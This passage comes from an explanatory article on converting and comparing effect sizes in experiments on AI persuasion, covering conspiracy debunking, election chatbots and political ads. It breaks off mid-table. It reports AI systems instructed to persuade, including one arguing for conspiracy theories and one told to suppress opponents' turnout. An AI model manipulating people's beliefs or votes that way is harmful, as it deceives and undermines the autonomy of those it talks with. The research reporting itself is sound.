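If a paper reports only the two shares, the same relationship gives d, because Φ⁻¹(63%) − Φ⁻¹(50%) is 0.33. Converting d to scale points requires an SD, which the paper may not report. Using an SD from another study means guessing that the two studies have similar SDs. The rise from 50% to 63% equals 9 points if the SD is 27, but 6.7 points if it is 20 and 11.7 if it is 35.

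### The same nine points on a less popular policy

Suppose the control group's average is 20 instead of 50, and the AI again adds 9 points. Support rises from about 13% to 22%.

| Control average | Supporters, control | Supporters, AI | Increase, in percentage points | Persuasion rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3% | 21.8% | 8.5 | 10% | 1.82 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 63.1% | 13.1 | 26% | 1.71 |
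| 80 | 86.7% | 92.6% | 5.9 | 44% | 1.92 |

In every row, d is 0.33 and the probability of superiority is 59%, because neither depends on the midpoint. The increase in supporters is largest for the policy that divides people evenly, because it has the most people just below 50. The persuasion rate is highest for the popular policy, because few people are left to persuade.

The top and bottom rows are rougher estimates than the middle one. With an average of 20 and an SD of 27, a bell curve puts 23% of people below 0, the slider's minimum, so real ratings with that average and SD must have a different shape.

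Medical researchers have used this conversion for years to explain results to doctors. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* provides a lookup table based on bell curves with equal SDs. In that table, a treatment with a standardized difference of 0.5 prevents a bad outcome in 19 of every 100 patients if 50 would have had it without the treatment, but in only 6 if 10 would have.

Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested the conversion on the records of 4,278 patients in ten trials of drugs for schizophrenia. They calculated d from patients' symptom scores, used it to predict how many more patients would respond to the better drug, and compared the prediction with the actual number. They repeated this for definitions of "response" ranging from a 10% to a 90% reduction in symptoms. One comparison, of olanzapine with a placebo, had a d of 0.34, almost the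 same as the invented AI effect. The increases below are in percentage points, converted from the paper's "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must take a drug for one more to respond.

| Reduction in symptoms that counts as a response | Responding on placebo | Predicted increase | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 13.5 | 16.9 |
| 30% | 26% | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| 50% | 16% | 9.6 | 9.0 |
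| 70% | 6% | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The predictions match the pattern of the actual results but are off by up to 3.4 percentage points. Across all comparisons, 35 of 36 predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the actual result. This test is lenient because the intervals were wide, with the one for the top row running from 5 to 29 percentage points.

Furukawa and Leucht also tested a shortcut by Kraemer and Kupfer that requires only d. It takes the chance that a treated person does better than an untreated one and subtracts the chance of the reverse. For the invented AI, that is 59% minus 41%, or about 19 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. Only 20 of the 36 predictions made this way fell within the intervals, and the predictions were nearly always too optimistic. The shortcut gives 19 for both the evenly divided policy and the unpopular one, although the invented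 AI adds 13 supporters per 100 people on the first and 8.5 on the second, so the 19 can't be read as a number of converts.

### From an odds ratio to d

Researchers who pool studies often have an odds ratio from one paper and a d from another. The usual conversion is

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

where ln is the natural logarithm and √3 ÷ π is about 0.551. R Documentation's *or2smd*, a help page for the statistics program R, credits this method to Hasselblad and Hedges (1995). *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) follows a version by Chinn (2000).

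The invented AI's odds ratio is about 1.71. Its natural logarithm is about 0.535, and multiplying that by 0.551 gives a d of about 0.295. The true d is 0.333, so the formula underestimates the effect by more than a tenth, even though the invented data have no noise and follow a perfect bell curve.

The formula underestimates the shift in opinion because the invented ratings follow a bell curve, while Chinn's method assumes a logistic curve with the same average and SD. The two curves look alike, but the logistic curve has a taller peak and longer tails, with about 14% more people right at the average. If the invented ratings were logistic, a 9-point shift would carry more people over the midpoint. Support would rise to 64.7% instead of 63.1%, the odds ratio would be 1.83, and the formula would return 0.333.

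The logistic curve does have one very convenient property. If ratings follow it, the logarithm of the odds of being a supporter is

(π ÷ √3) × (average − cut-off) ÷ SD

The logarithm of the odds ratio is the AI group's log odds minus the control group's. If attitudes follow a logistic distribution, the cut-off appears in both terms and cancels out, leaving (π ÷ √3) × d, as *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (2026) proves. The result is then the same whether researchers count supporters from 50, 60 or 75. Under a normal distribution the cut-off does affect the result, which is why the odds ratio above varied between 1.71 and 1.92.

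The R help page also lists a method by Cox that assumes normal distributions. A common form of this method divides the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.65. *PROTOCOL: Residential energy efficiency interventions*, the plan for a review of home energy programmes, uses this form.

| Control average | Odds ratio | d from the logistic formula | d from dividing by 1.65 | True d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
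| 50 | 1.71 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 1.92 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Dividing by 1.65 works better when opinion is evenly split, and the logistic formula works better when it is lopsided. The Φ⁻¹ method gives 0.33 in all three rows, so it is the better choice when a paper reports both shares and the ratings are roughly bell-shaped.

Converting odds ratios that adjust for people's first ratings causes a much larger error. In the invented experiment, the final ratings of people who started at exactly 50 have an SD of only 11.8, so the AI's 9 points raise support among them from 50% to 78%. That is an odds ratio of 3.5, compared with 1.71 for the whole group. The formula converts 3.5 to a d of 0.69, which is about twice the ordinary d and close to the 0.76 obtained by dividing by the residual SD.

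The odds ratio of 1.812 from the GPT-4 debate experiment is adjusted in this way for people's first answers. The formula converts it to 0.33, the same as the invented AI's d, but the match means little because the experiment's 0.33 measures GPT-4's lead over human debaters, in units of the spread among people who gave the same first answer.

### When opinion has two humps

The bell-curve formula can fail badly on divisive issues. Take the public described earlier, in which half the people average 20 and half average 80, with an SD of 15 in each camp. The overall average is 50 and the overall SD is 33.5. If a message moves everyone up by 9 points, the formula predicts

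Φ(9 ÷ 33.5) = 61%

or a rise in support of 10.6 percentage points. To get the real figure, apply the formula to each camp separately. The opponents now average 29, which puts 8.1% of them above 50, up from 2.3%. Among the supporters, the share above 50 goes from 97.7% to 99.5%. Overall support rises from 50% to 53.8%, so the formula predicted nearly three times as many new supporters as there were.

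The error is just as bad in the other direction. A researcher who knew only that support rose from 50% to 53.8% and that the SD was 33.5 would infer a shift of about 3 points instead of 9.

When opinion is split into two camps, the formula can also underestimate the change in support. If the camps average 45 and 80, each with an SD of 10, the same 9-point shift moves much of the lower camp over the midpoint. Support rises by 17 percentage points, but the formula predicts 12. The rise depends on how many people start just below 50, which can't be determined from the overall average and SD.

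Converting to the probability of superiority is more accurate. When people cluster around 20 and 80, the formula gives 57.5% and the true value is 58.4%. The probability of superiority compares people at every point on the scale, so having few people around 50 hardly affects it.

### Piles of identical answers

On real sliders, answers also cluster at a few round numbers. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) looked at ratings from a public website where visitors name a conspiracy theory they find credible and a chatbot tries to talk them out of it. The most common pair of ratings was 100 before the chat and 100 after, given by 9% of people. Another 6% answered 0 both times, and 3% answered 50 both times. Visitors to such a site aren't typical survey participants, and Dollman suspects that some were trolling.

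Respondents who answered 50 may have chosen it to show they were unsure, or they may not have moved the slider, which started at 50.

Answers clustered at 50 are a problem because researchers use the midpoint to decide who counts as a supporter. Suppose 6% of a control group answer exactly 50 and the rest split evenly above and below it. Support is 47% if supporters must answer above 50, and 53% if 50 is enough. A message that moved only the people at 50, each to 51, would raise the first figure by 6 percentage points but the average by only 0.06 points.

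Clusters of responses at 0 and 100 are less of a problem for counting how many people cross the midpoint, since few people at the extremes are about to cross it. But these clusters mean that a single SD describes both people whose attitudes move and people whose attitudes don't.

### People who respond differently

The formulas assume that a message shifts everyone by about the same amount. If the AI instead moves three people in ten by 30 points and the rest not at all, as in the earlier example, support rises by 11 percentage points for both policies. The formula gives 13 for the evenly divided policy and 8.5 for the unpopular one. Large moves by a few people matter more when the midpoint is far away, because someone at 20 stays below the midpoint after a 9-point move but reaches it after a 30-point move.

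Unequal movement also raises the AI group's SD to 30.3, so using each group's own SD in the formula predicts increases of 12 and 11 percentage points, both close to the true values. Using separate SDs instead of a pooled one therefore gives some protection against conversion errors, though it wouldn't help in the two-camp example, where the SDs were equal.

AI conversations appear to differ in how evenly they change people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both kinds changed average belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the theory. Two messages with similar average effects could therefore convert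 different numbers of people.

### A check on conspiracy beliefs

The conspiracy experiments of Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) are among the most widely reported in the field, and their results are hard to convert with these formulas. In two experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence tailored to their reasons. A control group talked with the AI about something else. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20%.

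*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data they released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers with complete ratings, and the drop is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

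The 20% drop is a share of people's initial belief, not 20 scale points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reported both units for a similar experiment. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or 11.81%, which implies a starting level of about 85. From the same level, a 20% drop would be about 17 points.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 design with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. It reports the average change, a d and the share of participants who fell below the midpoint, which are the three numbers needed to check a conversion. The participants were people in the US and UK with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. One group debated Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI, and the control group talked with it about their experiences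 with the fire department.

| Outcome | Debated the AI | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief, in scale points | −7.06 | +0.82 |
| SD of the changes | 16.65 | 5.77 |
| Share below the midpoint afterwards | 12% | under 1% |

The difference in average change is 7.88 points, and the researchers report a d of 0.63. Pooling the two SDs in the table gives 12.5, and 7.88 ÷ 12.5 is 0.63, so this d is based on change scores.

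If 1% of the control group ended up below the midpoint, a shift of 0.63 SD should put about 4.5% of the AI group there. That figure uses the SD of the changes, but the formula calls for the SD of the ratings, which was probably larger. With an SD of 15, the prediction drops to 3.6%. The actual share was 12%, about three times as high.

Converting the odds ratio also goes wrong. The formula turns the odds ratio of about 25 (a logarithm of 3.22) into a d of 1.78. Chance alone can't explain the gap between 1.78 and 0.63, because the confidence interval for the logarithm, from 1.65 to 6.11, corresponds to a d between 0.91 and 3.4.

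The mismatch comes mainly from the entry rule. Ballot and colleagues excluded anyone whose first rating was below the midpoint of 50, because there is no point in debunking a theory for someone who doesn't believe it. Boissin and colleagues did the same. The rule leaves nobody in the lower half of the scale when the experiment starts, so the ratings look like a bell curve with one side cut off. Almost nobody in the control group is then below 50, and the odds ratio depends on a handful of people. With about 187 people in the control group, the published figures are consistent with only one person crossing below 50. If two had crossed, the odds ratio would have been about 12 instead of 25.

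The AI's effect also varied widely from person to person. Changes in the control group had an SD of 5.8 points, which gives an idea of how much answers vary without persuasion. In the AI group, the SD was 16.7. If the ordinary variation was the same in both groups and unrelated to the effect of the debate, the effect had an SD of about 15.6 points, twice its average. Many people must have barely moved, while others fell far enough to go from firm belief to doubt, since the average drop of 7 points wouldn't take someone from 80 to below 50.

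The formula does quite well on another comparison in the same study. A third group debated the same AI, but the researchers told them it was a person. Their belief fell by 5.88 points more than that of the group that knew it was an AI (d = 0.30), and 18% of them ended up below the midpoint. The log odds ratio between these two groups is 0.46, which converts to a d of 0.25. Part of that agreement may be luck, because the 0.30 again seems to come from change scores and the interval for the 0.46 includes zero. But both groups had passed the same entry rule and argued with the same AI, so their ratings probably had similarly shaped distributions, and neither group's share below the midpoint was close to zero.

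### Which conversions are exact

| Conversion | What it needs | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| One agreement scale to another | The ends of both scales | Exact as arithmetic |
| Scale points to d, or back | The SD behind the d | Exact |
| Two shares to an odds ratio | The shares | Exact |
| Odds ratio to a share of supporters | An unadjusted odds ratio and the control group's share | Exact |
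| Two shares to a persuasion rate | The shares and how many people got the message | Exact if the message put nobody off |
| d to probability of superiority | Bell curves with equal SDs | Approximate, but close even with two camps |
| Average to share above the midpoint | Each group's average and SD, and a bell curve | Approximate; poor with two camps or an entry rule |
| Odds ratio to d | An unadjusted odds ratio and a logistic curve | Approximate; off by a tenth in a good case |
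| Averages or shares to the number who switched sides | Each person's two ratings | Impossible without them |
| Attitudes to signatures or votes | A record of what people did | Impossible without it |

Readers can't calculate how many people switched sides even if a paper reports every average, SD and share, because that number also depends on the correlation between people's first and final ratings. In the invented AI group, the correlation was 0.9 and 31% of opponents switched. If the correlation were 0.66, as in the disclosure experiment, 42% would have switched, but the average would still be 59, the SD 27 and final support 63%.

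## Which comparison and which people a result describes

Two results in scale points may not be comparable even if they come from identical sliders, because a result also depends on what the researchers subtracted and whose ratings they averaged. None of the conversion formulas corrects for these differences.

### What the researchers subtract

Suppose the invented experiment had a fourth group, which talked with an AI that argued against the policy and lowered the average rating from 50 to 41. The researchers could compare the group that talked with the favourable AI with the control group, with its own earlier ratings, or with the group that talked with the opposing AI. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if every group's average rating would have risen by 2 points anyway, perhaps because people liked the policy more after thinking about it further.

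| Comparison | No drift | Drift of +2 in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable AI minus control | 59 − 50 = 9 | 61 − 52 = 9 |
| Favourable AI minus own earlier ratings | 59 − 50 = 9 | 61 − 50 = 11 |
| Opposing AI minus own earlier ratings | 41 − 50 = −9 | 43 − 50 = −7 |
| Favourable AI minus opposing AI | 59 − 41 = 18 | 61 − 43 = 18 |

Subtracting people's earlier ratings from their later ones counts drift, the change that would have happened without any message, as persuasion. Taking the gap between people who received opposite messages removes the drift but adds the effects of both messages together. Half of the gap is always the average of the two effects, so readers can halve an 18-point gap to compare it with a 9-point effect of one message. They can't tell from the gap alone whether one AI caused most of it.

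Using opposite messages lets researchers run smaller experiments. If both messages are equally persuasive, the gap between them is twice as large as the effect of either one, so an experiment needs only about a quarter as many people per group to detect it.

### Harris votes and Carney votes

In a US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random. Lin and colleagues ran further election experiments in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) in 2025. None of the three had a control group that talked about something else.

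The supplement reports intended votes in two ways. The table gives the increase in intended votes for a candidate, in percentage points with 95% intervals, among people who talked with the AI supporting that candidate.

| Candidate | Against the opposite AI | Against own earlier answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) | 0.9 |
| Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 1.4 (0.6 to 2.3) | 0.8 |
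| Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 5.0 (3.2 to 6.8) | 3.4 |
| Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | 7.2 (4.5 to 9.9) | 2.6 |

Random assignment gave both American groups about the same share of Harris voters at the start. That share rose by 2.1 points among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI. The gap between the groups reached 3.1 points, so the share must have fallen by about 0.9 points among people who talked with the pro-Trump AI (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

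With no control group, nobody knows how the share would have changed without persuasion. If it would have stayed the same, the pro-Harris AI raised it by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump AI lowered it by 0.9 points. If any chat would have raised it by 0.6 points, each AI moved it by about 1.5 points, in opposite directions.

A campaign might care more about Harris's lead over Trump, which counts each voter who switches between them twice. Her lead differed between the two AI groups by 3.1 plus 2.2, or 5.3 points. The same American conversations can therefore give a result of 1.5, 2.1, 3.1 or 5.3 percentage points of intended votes, all correctly calculated.

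The Canadian subtraction for Mark Carney is less reliable. The 8.4-point gap applies to the standard version of the AI, but half of the participants talked with a version instructed to avoid facts and evidence, for which the gap was about 4.4 points. Across both versions, it was about 6.4 points. It is unclear from the supplement which versions the 5.0-point figure covers. If it covers both, the pro-Poilievre AI lowered support for Carney by about 1.4 points instead of 3.4. Both figures for Pierre Poilievre are for the standard version, so subtracting one from the other is more reliable.

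### A scale from one candidate to the other

Lin and colleagues' main outcome was the candidate slider, on which the two AI groups differed by 2.9 points in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a one-way effect of 9.4 points for British political issues, measured against a control group. Halving the election results to estimate one-way effects gives about 5 points for Canada and Poland and 1.4 for the US. The British conversations therefore moved people nearly twice as far as the Canadian ones, even though the unhalved Canadian and Polish figures are slightly larger than 9.4.

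*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the American result as an increase of around 2 to 3 points in support for the candidate the AI favoured. That figure matches the gap between the two AIs better than it matches the average effect of one conversation.

Even after halving, a candidate slider differs somewhat from an agreement scale. An argument against Trump moves people toward Harris on the slider, even if they don't like her any better. Suppose someone separately rates Harris 60 and Trump 50, and a conversation changes these ratings to 64 and 46. Each rating has moved by 4 points, so the gap between them has grown by 8. How far this person moves a single slider depends on how they convert that gap into a slider position, which the experiment can't show.

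Vargiu and Nai, who refereed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, asked in the peer review file whether making people weigh the candidates against each other had inflated the effects. The researchers replied that intended votes had changed to a similar degree. This shows that the conversations affected more than the slider, but it doesn't rule out inflation, because a change of 3 points on the scale and a change of 3 percentage points in intended votes could match by coincidence. Separate ratings of each candidate would have been a better test.

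A fourth experiment reported two kinds of comparison in the same table. Before Massachusetts voted on legalizing psychedelics in 2024, 501 people rated the proposal from 0 to 100. Strong opponents talked with either an AI that supported the proposal or a control AI, and strong supporters talked with either an AI that opposed it or a control AI. Everyone else talked with an AI that either supported or opposed the proposal.

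| Starting opinion | People | Comparison | Difference, in scale points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | AI in favour minus control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| In between | 193 | AI in favour minus AI against | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters | 209 | AI against minus control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The intervals are too wide to show whether people in between or strong opponents are easier to persuade. The 22.7 points for people in between is the largest figure, but it amounts to about 11.4 points in each direction, which is less than the 14.8 for strong opponents.

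### Results for initial opponents

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' average of 9.4 points covers everyone who talked with an AI. Among people who initially disagreed with the position it argued for, the effect was 15.2 points. In the 500 most promising conversations, the effect was 15.9 points for everyone and 26.5 for those who initially disagreed. Looking only at initial opponents therefore multiplies the result by about 1.6, and looking only at those 500 conversations multiplies it by about 1.7. Doing both gives a result 2.8 times the 9.4-point average.

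Opponents' ratings have more room to rise. In the invented experiment, people who start below 50 have an average rating of 28.5, so they could rise by 71.5 points on average, while those who start above 50 could rise by only 28.5. If persuasion closed the same fraction of everyone's distance to 100, an overall effect of 9.4 points would be about 13.4 among opponents and 5.4 among supporters. If British opinions were spread the same way, the extra room to rise would explain about two thirds of the gap between 9.4 and 15.2. Opponents may also have heard fewer of the arguments for the policy, so that more of what the AI told them was new.

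Regression to the mean can produce a similar pattern without any difference in persuasion. If the average and spread of ratings would otherwise stay the same, the change to expect in a group chosen by its first ratings is

expected change = (1 − r) × (everyone's average − the group's average)

where r is the correlation between first and final ratings. For the invented opponents, this is 0.1 × (50 − 28.5), or about 2.2 points. If the AI moves everyone by exactly 9 points, opponents will appear to rise by 11.2 and supporters by 6.8. A researcher who relied on these changes would conclude that the AI worked 60% better on opponents.

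The distortion is larger when the question is noisier or the group is more extreme. If the correlation were 0.75 instead of the original 0.9, the opponents would appear to rise by 14.4 points. People who start below 25 would appear to rise by 13 points even with the original correlation.

Selecting the control group in the same way corrects for this. In the invented example, opponents in the control group also rise by 2.2 points, and subtracting this from 11.2 leaves the true effect of 9. The Massachusetts experiment did this by comparing strong opponents with other strong opponents. Regression to the mean shouldn't inflate Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 15.2 either, provided that the controls in that comparison were also opponents. But subtracting the control group's change doesn't alter how much room people had to move, so the 15.2 still can't be taken as the effect on the general public.

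Lin and colleagues' data on voting likelihood show how misleading changes within groups selected by their starting answers can be. Among Carney supporters who were less than 100% sure they would vote, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points after they talked with the pro-Carney AI. Among those who started at 100%, it fell by 1.2 points. But the difference between Carney supporters who talked with the standard pro-Carney AI and those who talked with the pro-Poilievre one was only 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.7. Much of the 5.4-point rise may therefore be regression to the mean, or the effect of any conversation about the election. The researchers suggest regression to the mean as the likely reason for a similar fall among Polish voters who started at 100%.

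### About 4 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland

Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. That figure is one AI's effect on voters who favored the other candidate, while the 10 points for Canada and Poland is the gap between two opposing AIs across all participants. The American figure comparable to the 10 is 2.9, so the effect in Canada and Poland was about 3.5 times as large. Using the 3.9 would give a ratio of only about 2.5.

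Part of this difference comes from what people talked about. Half of the American conversations focused on the candidates' personal qualities, while all the Canadian and Polish ones focused on policy. The regression in the supplement implies a gap of about 3.8 points for the American policy conversations and about 2 points for those about personal qualities. Comparing only the policy conversations reduces the ratio to about 2.6 to 1.

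Lin and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the rest of the difference. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so there was less left to tell them. The US has a two-party contest, while Canadian and Polish voters choose among several parties. And the AI in the US study may have sent mixed messages, because it was instructed both to win over the other side's supporters and to make them less likely to vote.

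One referee suspected that the research design was partly responsible, and also pointed to political polarization. Many Americans started at 0 or 100, and most of those who already favoured the AI's candidate had almost no room to move. This can't be the whole explanation, because Trump supporters had plenty of room to move toward Harris but moved only about 4 points.

The Massachusetts result makes it unlikely that Americans are simply harder for an AI to persuade. It fits the idea that familiarity with the candidates matters, since few people had probably heard as much about a psychedelics proposal as about Trump. But the proposal also differed from the presidential race in other ways, and none of the experiments randomly varied familiarity, the number of parties or the mixed instructions, so these explanations remain guesses.

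The AI's instructions made as much difference as the country did. When the researchers told the AI not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland, which made the Polish result smaller than the American one.

### Does conversation beat a written message?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did find a clear advantage, and wrote that their result "contrasts sharply" with the earlier work.

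Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, or for an assigned side if the person was neutral. Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to their background, or had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

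The treatments generally moved attitudes by 0.05 to 0.08 units on a 2-unit scale. This is 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, though a reader could easily mistake it for 5 to 8. The researchers estimate they could detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments. If this means the usual 80% chance of detection, the 95% interval around each difference extends about 1 point either way.

The main text of the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gives a p-value below 0.001 instead of a confidence interval. The p-value limits how wide that interval can be.

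| Experiment | Effect of the message | Extra effect of conversation | 95% interval for the extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 2.5 to 4 | No clear difference | About 1 point either side of the estimate |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 | At widest, 1.2 to 4.7 |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 | At widest, 1.5 to 5.7 |

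The studies conflict when their results are compared in scale points. An advantage of 3 points would have been twice the smallest difference Argyle and colleagues could detect, but they didn't find one on either topic.

The conflict is much weaker if conversation's advantage grows in proportion to the message's effect. In the British data, the advantage was about half of that effect. Half of an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is about 1.3 to 2 points, close to the smallest difference that Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect. They could have missed an advantage of that size in one experiment, but missing it in both is less likely, especially as the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations.

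The two teams also tested different conversations. The American ones lasted a few minutes at most, while the British ones averaged nine minutes and used newer models. Motivational interviewing, in which the AI was told not to introduce new arguments, was often the least effective of the American treatments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues similarly found that deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views, did worse than just telling the AI to be persuasive, while emphasising facts and evidence did best. Conversation may help mainly when the AI uses the extra time to supply information. An experiment could test this by varying length and the amount of information separately, in both messages and conversations.

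The studies' results differ more on how persuasive AI is. Argyle and colleagues' American participants all started out opposed or neutral, so the closest British comparison for their conversations is the 15.2-point effect among initial opponents, rather than the 9.4-point effect among all participants. The 15.2-point effect is about four to six times as large as the American effects. More than a quarter of the Americans were neutral, which may explain a little of the difference. Differences in the issues, models and length of the conversations could all have contributed to the rest.

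## Claims that AI persuades more than advertising or canvassing

Commentators often say that a chatbot moved American voters about four times as far as a political advertisement does. Bailey and Torres, for example, note that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after talking with a pro-Harris AI, an effect they call "roughly four times larger" than the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

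Lin and colleagues, who ran the experiment, were more cautious during peer review. They drafted a passage in reply to a referee that described their effects as "not that much larger than effects observed from traditional political advertisements", particularly in the US presidential race. The exchange is in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The same referee later asked them to soften another phrase, "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". The same data can support both "four times" and "not that much larger", because the ratio depends on which voters are included and which comparison is used.

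### Recomputing the ratio

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments.

| | AI conversations (Lin and colleagues) | Ads (Coppock and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | About six minutes of chat | One campaign ad, sometimes two |
| Question | Which of two candidates they preferred | How favourably they saw the candidate the ad promoted or attacked |
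| Scale | 0 to 100 | 1 to 5 |
| Sample | 2,306 Americans from online panels | 34,000 Americans, weighted to match the population |
| Comparison | The opposite AI, or people's own earlier answers | People who watched a car insurance ad |

The ads moved favourability in the intended direction by an average of 0.049 steps, or 1.2 points out of 100, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.2. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects eight errors in the paper but leaves this average unchanged.

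The AI's effect of 3.9 points is 3.2 times the ads' 1.2. But the AI figure covers only people who supported the other candidate, while the ad figure covers everyone who watched an ad, including people who already liked the candidate. The table compares other pairings.

| AI result | AI effect | Ad result | Ad effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters, pro-Harris AI | 3.9 | All viewers | 1.2 | 3.2 |
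| All voters, gap between the two AIs | 2.9 | All viewers | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| All voters, half that gap | 1.4 | All viewers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trump supporters, pro-Harris AI | 3.9 | Republicans, pro-Democratic ads | 1.0 | 4.0 |

For voters in general, the third row is the fairest comparison, because half the gap between the AIs is the average effect of one conversation. The ratio of 1.2 has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 6, which is wide mostly because the ads' effect is uncertain. These two studies therefore don't show that AI persuades the average voter more than an ad does.

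The claim is better supported when the comparison is limited to opponents. Republicans who watched a pro-Democratic ad moved about 1.0 point in the intended direction, and the 3.9-point effect for AI is about four times that. But the interval for the ads runs from −0.8 to 2.7 points. If the ads' true effect were 2.7 points, the ratio would be only 1.4, and if it were zero, the ratio would be undefined.

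Democrats who watched pro-Republican ads moved 0.7 points away from the Republican side, a result that could easily be chance. The AI moved Harris supporters about 2.3 points toward Trump. The ratio of these effects isn't meaningful because they have opposite signs, but the AI's effect was about 3 points larger, the same difference as among Trump supporters.

(The 2.3 comes from Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which gives it for Trump voters and the shift of almost four points for Harris voters. Bailey and Torres probably have the two the right way round. The regression in Lin and colleagues' supplement implies a gap between the AIs of about 3.7 points among Trump supporters and 2.2 among Harris supporters.)

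There are other ways to get a ratio of four, so we can't tell from the number alone how it was calculated. Dividing 0.049 by the scale's five options instead of its range of four gives an ad effect of 1.0, and so a ratio of 4.0. The 2020 ads may also have been less effective than the 2016 ads.

### Differences that remain after conversion

A given change in a candidate's favourability rating doesn't correspond to a fixed change in people's choice between candidates. Suppose people place themselves on the candidate slider at 50 plus half the difference between their ratings of the two candidates. An ad that raises one rating by 1.2 points then moves the slider by 0.6 points. The AI's effect of 1.4 points is more than twice that, but only about 1.2 times the ad's effect on the rating.

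Other results from the same experiments suggest the opposite. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they felt about the two parties, which is closer to a favourability question. In the US, people who had talked with AIs supporting opposing candidates differed by 0.0 points in their feelings toward Democrats and 0.3 toward Republicans. In Canada, the gaps with the standard versions of the AI were 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives, compared with 10.0 on the candidate slider. The AI argued about candidates rather than parties, so ratings of the candidates might have moved more. Still, the AI's effect could have been much smaller on a favourability question than on the slider.

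Both studies also measured how people intended to vote, and these results are more closely comparable. The ads raised the intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.1. Half the gap between the two AIs is 1.5 points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump. The AI's figures are higher, but chance could explain the difference.

The timing also differed, since Coppock and colleagues' ads ran from the primaries until election day, while the AI argued about two nominees in a general election. General-election ads moved favourability 3.1 points more than primary ads, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.4. If that difference is real, the ads most comparable to the AI conversations moved favourability by more than 1.2 points, and perhaps by more than the AI did.

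People also approached the two kinds of message differently. A campaign ad is obviously meant to win votes, whereas the researchers introduced the AI as neutral and non-judgemental and revealed its persuasive instructions only afterwards, according to the supplement. According to Nature Asia's press release on the AI experiments, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), however, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Disclosing such instructions made the chatbot less persuasive in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so a campaign that had to identify its chatbot might persuade fewer people than these results suggest.

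### Ads and chatbots in the same experiment

Most of these problems disappear when researchers randomly assign people to an ad or a chatbot and ask everyone the same question. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, did this with 5,267 people on three issues. Some chatted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some watched a real 30- to 60-second campaign ad, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The effects below are converted from a five-point agreement scale.

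| Issue | Chatbot, in scale points | Ad, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
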